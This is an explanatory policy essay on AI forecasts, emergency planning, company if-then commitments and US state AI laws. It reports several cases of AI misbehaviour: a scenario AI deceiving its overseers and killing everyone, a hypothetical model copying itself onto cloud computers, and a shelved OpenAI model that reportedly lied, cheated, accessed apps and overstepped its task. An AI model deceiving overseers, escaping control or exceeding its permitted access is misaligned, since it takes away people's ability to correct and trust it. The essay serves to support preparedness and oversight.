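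The review also cites older research suggesting that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they make the forecast. That research used little data, but the 2023 survey and the FRI experts both fit the pattern, with medians 24 years ahead.

### What the measurements show

Measured progress gives planners firmer evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then has models attempt them. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the best time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were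 doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. Under the earlier trend, they doubled every seven months, or grew about threefold each year.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, has been even faster. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

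Forecasters have struggled to keep up with AI progress. FRI's experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would take a person 3 hours and 24 minutes. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

But forecasters can overcorrect. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed in January that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after one model reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called that guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure was close to the January guess, although the harder tasks make the two difficult to compare.

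The doubling time of AI time horizons is better established than their length in hours. A blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), changed the doubling time by less than 10% but found that the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

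The main doubt is whether success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to ordinary work. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own office, and that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

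*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their own researchers' use of AI. The trend implied that AI would complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success by September. Naam's ratios imply a real figure of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR had measured only about three hours at that success rate in May. But even three hours is about 15 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are.

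Someone planning for cyberattacks should pay most attention to the fast trend, because an attacker can easily check whether a break-in worked. Leila's work on disputed insurance claims involves more judgement, so tests like Epoch's are a better guide for her.

### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on trends, war games, expert advice and Kokotajlo's experience as a researcher at OpenAI.

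In the story, a fictional American company automates its programming in early 2027, then its research, and has AI far beyond human ability by the end of the year. When staff find signs that the AI is deceiving them, a small committee has to decide whether to continue. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control.

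*AI 2027* states that its aim is predictive accuracy, so it is closer to a forecast than most scenarios are. The year 2027 was only its estimate of the most likely year, and its median estimates were later, but many readers took 2027 as the expected date.

The *AI 2027* scenario makes predictions precise enough to score, which is rare and admirable. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. They were grading their own scenario, and other ways of averaging the results gave figures from 58% to 84%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the events the scenario sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

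These forecasts have moved a good deal since. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that a new model impressed Kokotajlo so much that he reduced the length of the tasks he thought such an AI would need to handle from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any would. This is a serious weakness, because an arbitrary choice of threshold can move the date by months even if everyone agrees on the trend.

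By November, Lifland, Halstead and all their colleagues on *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. They changed their forecasts mainly because of one outside estimate of how fast the AI company Anthropic was improving its models.

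### The British scenarios for 2030

The British government took a different approach. For the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, its Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030. They vary in how capable AI is, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The office gave them no probabilities:

- In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful and freely available models behave in ways nobody intended.
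- In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", companies use narrower systems to replace many workers, and the public turns against AI.
- In "AI 'Wild West'", many groups have moderately capable AI, and criminals and hostile states misuse it.
- In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", very capable systems spread through the economy, and nobody is sure they are safe.
- In "AI Disappoints", progress and adoption are slower than people had hoped.

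Suppose a government is deciding whether to hire 50 people to test AI models. They would be useful in at least three of these futures, and in "AI Disappoints" they would cost a few million pounds a year for little benefit. A national retraining programme would cost far more and matters most in "AI Disrupts the Workforce". The government might hire the testers now and agree on a level of job losses at which it would start retraining.

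The British scenarios need updating, because AI has improved so much since 2023 that "AI Disappoints" now looks plausible only as a story about slow adoption. They also contain little of the practical detail that makes *AI 2027* useful. A planner could use the British scenarios to compare policies, and *AI 2027* to ask who would tell the government, and how soon, if a company automated its research.

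### Working one trigger

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to stop debating exact dates and treat AI forecasts as defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. Planners can then use forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, including uncomfortable ones, and use triggers to decide when to reconsider.

One trigger the review suggests is an AI that can complete several-week software projects without help. Two weeks is about 80 working hours. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing at METR's trend, it would go from 27 hours to 80 in about six months, or in 11 months at the older, slower rate, but with only a 50% success rate.

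If AI automated more than half of AI research, plans that assume AGI is decades away would need revision. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Even the simplest extrapolation of these figures is uncertain. If the share keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, it will pass 50% in February 2027. If it kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have passed 50% by October 2026. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

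The two percentages also measure different things. The RAND trigger concerns AI research in general, while Anthropic's figure covers one company. Claude "led" work that people still supervised, and such work isn't necessarily "substantially automated". Anthropic's estimate also relies on ratings by its own models. The RAND trigger doesn't define its unit, so half of research could mean half of the hours, projects or discoveries.

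The share of research that AI does is also different from how much AI speeds up progress. If AI did 26% of the work in no time and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. The 26% share and the 1.7 speedup could both be right, because AI also helps with work that people lead.

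Very few outsiders can check how fast AI companies are improving their models. METR spent months studying Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. But it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping competitors, which is a reasonable concern, but it means everyone else has to trust METR's judgement.

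Such access is still valuable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report that relied on a survey of the company's staff. It found the survey was too small and crude to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Outsiders can also run their own tests on public models. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using a newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older one. However, the pilot covered only one task, and no participants worked without AI.

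A government could turn the RAND suggestion into a usable trigger by choosing a measure, such as the share of research projects in which AI plans most of the experiments. It would apply the trigger to each leading company and have an outside evaluator confirm the number every three months. If a company refused to give the evaluator access, the government should treat the trigger as met, because otherwise companies could avoid it by keeping the number secret.

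The trigger must also be low enough to leave time to act. If a department needs six months to prepare and the share can rise by 25 points in that time, a trigger at 50% is too late. It should be about 25%, which Anthropic's figure has already passed.

### AI as a normal technology

Some experts think much of this effort is misdirected. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. They distinguish between building better AI models, turning them into useful products, and widespread adoption, which they think will take decades. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that electricity raised productivity in American factories only two to four decades after the factories began using it. Owners first had to rearrange their factories around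 the new motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to policies based on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. They regard such estimates as speculation because there are no comparable past cases to count and no accepted theory for calculating them. They favour resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source, for example through better cyber defences. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies because that would concentrate power and create a single point of failure.

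Several replies to this argument are partly convincing. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months. Very capable AI might also help businesses adopt it. More importantly, a dangerous model can do harm before most businesses have adopted it. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are shortest inside AI companies. These companies can use a new model in their own research the day it is ready, and if METR is right about Anthropic, this has already begun.

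Governments can't avoid probabilities altogether, since even a decision not to impose restrictions implies a judgment about how likely harm is. Resilience works best against harm that people can repair, and they may not be able to repair the harm from losing control of an AI system.

The essay is probably a better guide to office work as a whole than to AI research. Epoch's failed office tests support the essay's view that a high score does not mean a model can do a job well. Most of the resilience measures the essay recommends would also be worth having if Legg is right, so they belong in a robust plan. In a joint article for Asterisk magazine in November 2025, the two sides agreed that AI as powerful as *AI 2027* describes would not be a normal technology, and that companies should be more open about what they are building.

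### When a forecast changes the outcome

An AI forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most on AI often make the boldest forecasts. Such forecasts attract money, which buys computers that speed up progress. A company may also invest heavily just because it fears a rival's forecast is right. When OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, it is setting a target as well as making a prediction.

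A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. *AI 2027* includes a slowdown ending intended to show a more hopeful path. If alarm about 2027 leads governments or companies to slow AI development, the events predicted for that year may not happen and the forecast will look wrong, which would be another case of the preparedness paradox.

Forecasters can reduce the confusion by giving two forecasts, one that assumes nobody slows down and one for the world they expect. The 2027 forecast in the November update from Lifland and colleagues assumes no slowdown. A planner who copies the date should include that assumption, and anyone scoring the forecast in 2028 should first check whether the assumption held.

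## Preparing for an AI emergency

Governments can work out how they would respond to an AI emergency tomorrow without first settling when AI will become dangerous. Suppose an AI company finds that an unreleased model has copied itself onto computers rented from a cloud provider. Some agency has to take charge, and somebody needs the legal power to make the provider switch the machines off. Mengesha and colleagues use a case like this to argue that planners can often say what a response requires even when nobody can say how likely the emergency is.

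### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

Armed forces have long used *capability-based planning* to work out what they must be able to do across many scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues adapted it to AI in August 2026. They started with four kinds of emergency: people lose control of an AI system, a small group uses AI to take power, AI contributes to a biological disaster, or AI makes a serious cyberattack possible.

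The paper divides each of the four kinds using three yes-or-no distinctions. For cyberattacks, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. For loss of control, they are access again, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has already improved itself. Three distinctions give eight combinations for each kind, so there should be 32 scenarios. The paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations apparently have no scenario.

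The researchers then listed 65 things a government might need to do, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power. They rated each capability against each scenario with five questions:

1. Does the scenario call for it?
2. Could a competent government arrange it in time without having prepared?
3. Would the response fail without it?
4. How much would it help, from 1 (negligible) to 3 (enough to change the course of the crisis)?
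5. How much harm would it do in itself, from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe)?

In the example of the escaped model, cutting off the rented computers could decide the outcome if officials act before the model copies itself again. But a government with no legal power over the provider couldn't arrange that in an afternoon. If officials could stop the model only by shutting down a whole data centre, hospitals that keep their records there would lose access to them, so the measure would score badly on the last question.

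The ratings don't say what to buy. A government also needs a decision rule, and the researchers tried five.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | The scenario calls for it, it helps at least partly, and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive only | It would change the course of the crisis, and its side effects are not severe |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
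| No substitute | It helps at least partly, and the response would fail without it |
| Worst case | The same as "No substitute", but only in scenarios that threaten human survival |

Each rule ranks capabilities by the number of scenarios in which they count. All scenarios have equal weight, so the ranking still depends on which ones the planners include.

### What the pilot found

The team members did the rating themselves and had time for only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was "Decisive only", under which mobilising institutions counted in just 4% of scenarios and containing an AI system already in use ranked first, at 32%.

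Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this pattern holds, a government could start preparing before it has decided which risks it cares about most. That is plausible for cheap steps, but the pilot is weak evidence for it because all five rules reuse the same few ratings and so were always likely to produce similar lists. The researchers say their ranking is tentative.

In 62% of the ratings for loss-of-control scenarios, raters judged that the government would need the capability but couldn't arrange it in time without preparing. The figure was 57% for seizures of power, 38% for biological disasters and 36% for cyberattacks. The last two are probably lower because governments already have public health agencies and cyber defence teams. In some loss-of-control scenarios, raters judged that the response would fail if any one of 12 capabilities were missing. If each had a 90% chance of working,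 independently of the others, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time (0.9^12). However, the raters were guessing about events that have never happened, and a real government might find substitutes they didn't think of.

The paper recommends that governments name a lead institution for each kind of emergency and check that it already has working contacts at AI companies, cloud providers and foreign regulators. Both steps are cheap. The paper cites work from Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19, when having them beforehand would have been far better.

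A finance ministry would want a measure of what actual governments can already do and guidance on when to pay for the expensive items, but the method provides neither.

### Plans for one kind of emergency

Other groups have written about a narrower range of AI emergencies in more depth. In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats to national security. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a report on preparing for AI security incidents, and RAND published an outline plan for loss of control the following month. Mengesha and colleagues say that each of these covers only one kind of emergency. This is a little unfair to Wasil's paper, which discusses loss of control, the theft of a model and biological weapons.

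Comparing many kinds of AI emergency can show that one capability, such as a way to reach every large cloud provider at night, would help in many of them. Planning for a single emergency in detail can expose practical gaps, such as nobody having the providers' phone numbers. A government with little time could write one detailed plan, rehearse it, and then check which parts would also work in the other kinds of emergency.

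Britain has some of the processes it needs to prepare for an AI emergency. In 2026, the Cabinet Office assessed all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, had people look for flaws in the assessment. The Government Office for Science has also followed its 2023 AI scenarios with five new ones, described in Aldane's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Mengesha and colleagues found that every emergency in their library could happen in at least two of the five new scenarios, though most fitted "Take-off" much better than "Slow Burn".

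### How an if-then commitment works

In most AI emergencies, the company that built the model would be the first to know. Many leading developers have made *if-then commitments*, promises to take stated safety measures if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. A year later, Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, helped to popularise the name in a paper aimed at governments as well as companies. These commitments are attractive because people who expect dangerous AI in 2027 and those who expect it in 2060 can accept the same promise.

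OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for its models, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches "High", the company won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

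On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Another OpenAI model had recently exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also isolated more of its research computers from the internet and extended its automatic monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to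 stop the activity.

This example shows that a commitment can work without certainty, because "cannot rule out" was enough to start the measures. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI still began releasing the model on 3 September, less than four weeks later, at first only to businesses so that they could fix their own weaknesses.

Thresholds also differ between companies. One developer might act when a model can attack a well-defended bank without help, and another when it makes a skilled hacker twice as fast. The same model could cross one threshold but not the other, so a statement that a model is "below our threshold" means little unless the reader knows how that threshold is defined. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, calls for common measurements and incident reporting across countries, which would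 help.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says people had expected the model to be much better at working without help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls the decision a delay and says the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks. Persistence is useful in an assistant, but it can become a risk when a task runs into an access restriction.

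OpenAI's decision to give up a product weeks before launch, while rivals were releasing models quickly, is evidence that a company can hold back. But it is not a clear case of an if-then commitment, because the reported problem was the model's behavior and no published capability threshold explains the decision. Nobody outside the company knows exactly where "the bar" was or how far the model fell short. OpenAI wrote the tests, ran them and judged the results, and if it had decided to launch, the public might never have heard about the problem.

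Holding back a release also doesn't remove the danger from a model the company still uses internally. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged that development has to be safe inside the company too. By November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Two months would be a sensible delay if the company fixed the problem in that time, but outsiders mostly have to take its word that it did.

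### Whether companies will keep their promises

Critics of if-then commitments say companies will drop them when they become expensive. A developer that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers and staff without making the world any safer. Anthropic, which published the first such policy, seems to agree. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the version it adopted in February 2026 makes any slowdown depend on whether its rivals take measures that others can verify.

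Binding all the companies at once is a better reply than pointing out that OpenAI made real sacrifices twice in two months. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that AI companies needed to put competition aside on safety. He had also discussed a voluntary pause with staff, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that rivals might not agree to one. In November, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

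The most concrete plan is a joint standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies want to model it on FINRA, the American regulator that oversees brokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but a government agency supervises it and brokers generally can't opt out. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI companies plan to launch their body by early 2027 without government oversight. Unless that changes, it would lack the government backing that makes brokers follow FINRA's rules.

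The other objection is that outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's review of Anthropic shows that even a friendly outside check has limits, since the company redacted much of the key evidence. OpenAI now argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It admits that these documents won't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. They would at least give inspectors a written argument to test.

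The law has begun to help with both problems. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a promise in the framework can lead to a fine. A company can still legally weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and explain the change, which makes it harder to do so quietly.

### Rehearsing the day after

Companies are also preparing for the political consequences of a disaster. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months, or by October 2027.

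An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises, and that these "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's answer is reasonable, since hospitals hold fire drills without predicting a fire. But Curi reports that many leading AI researchers and executives consider a major incident inevitable. A company whose leaders believe that should be able to show what it is doing to prevent one.

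The purpose of the exercises matters too. Curi describes planning aimed mainly at educating members of Congress. Executives think regulation can't pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe. This planning wouldn't help a water company restart its pumps. AI companies may run other exercises that would, and OpenAI's August measures included some practical preparation for a breach. A regulator could ask for the objectives of a company's last three exercises and count how many of the exercises were about stopping the harm.

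### Does AI policy need a disaster?

The executives' plans fit the usual account of how shocks change policy, in which hurried officials turn to existing proposals. But three American states passed laws on advanced AI before any catastrophe. The duties below come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
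|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

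These laws are good evidence that politicians can act on AI without a disaster to prompt them. They are also cheap to obey. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of what they take in each year. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. These cases suggest that rules on publishing and reporting can pass without a disaster, but they are much weaker evidence that the same is true of rules that would stop a company from doing something profitable.

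The federal government has intervened in an AI release without a law. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer. Officials can make such a request quickly, but its success depends on the company's goodwill and on who is in office.

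Some companies have changed their minds as well. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs calls for mandatory federal safety rules and backs four more California bills, including some the company had previously declined to endorse. He cites the recent jump in capabilities as the reason. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, since one federal standard would be easier to comply with than fifty state ones. The summer's incidents with AI agents may also have influenced the company more than he says. They were closer to near misses than to disasters, and it would be a considerable improvement if near misses were enough to prompt changes like this.

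Mengesha and colleagues point out a gap in all the reporting laws, which rely on the recipient of an incident report being able to work out what happened and contain it. Even if a report arrives within 72 hours, it is of little use to an office with no technical staff.

### The autumn cyberattacks

The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026 is a harder test because people have now been harmed. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 notifications of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. Curi describes a campaign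 in which one hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers.

It is hard to credit these attacks with much policy change so far, mainly because many of the visible changes came first. All three states had passed their laws by July, and OpenAI called for federal rules on 9 September, when the rise had barely begun. The attacks more plausibly influenced the British government's October work on responding to an AI emergency, but officials were also reacting to the summer's incidents. In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. If a law passes, the election may have contributed more than the attacks.

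New laws may not be the best response. The British agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. A government that learned the right lesson would spend money on updating old software in hospitals and councils. It would also prepare for AI emergencies other than cyberattacks, and so avoid the mistake Britain made when it treated influenza as the only pandemic worth preparing for.

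### Acting too early or too late

Acting too early can waste money and do harm. Rules written before anyone understands a technology may address the wrong problem. OpenAI's framework concentrated on dangerous capabilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped over deception and overstepping, and the company had already said in August that it needed an approach beyond the framework. Heavy rules could delay useful medicines or keep security tools from the people defending hospitals. They could also favour the largest developers, which can best afford lawyers. Emergency powers are also dangerous, because a government that can shut down any data centre could use that power to take its critics' websites offline.

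Acting too late does harm that money may not repair. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A government can't hire and train a team of specialists during an attack that lasts a weekend. Laws written in the week after a catastrophe are likely to be either too harsh or copied from a draft that the best-prepared lobbyist had ready. Lehane argues that waiting too long is now the greater risk.

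Both sides are right, but about different measures. Suppose a response team costs $50 million a year and would prevent $2 billion of the damage from a $20 billion attack. By expected loss alone, the team is worth funding if the yearly chance of such an attack is above 2.5%. If the chance is only 1%, the team wastes some money, but the government can close it. A year-long halt to all advanced AI development would cost far more and would need much stronger evidence. It is sensible to take the cheap, reversible steps now and to agree in advance on what would justify the expensive ones. Early rules should also expire on a set date unless legislators renew them.

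### Checking whether a government or company is ready

- Ask who would take charge tonight if a model escaped, then phone that person. A government should have a name for each kind of emergency.
- Ask which law would let that person order a cloud provider to switch off a customer's machines, and how many hours it would take.
- Read the company's thresholds. Two outsiders with the same test results should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed one.
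- Find out who can overrule a decision to hold back a model, and whether the company has ever held one back at real cost.
- Ask what outside evaluators saw, what the company redacted, and whether they could publish a verdict it disliked.
- Look at the last exercise. It should have tested how to stop the harm and restore services, and someone should own each unfinished lesson.
- Follow one incident report from the company to the government. Somebody at the other end should be able to understand it and act on it the same day.
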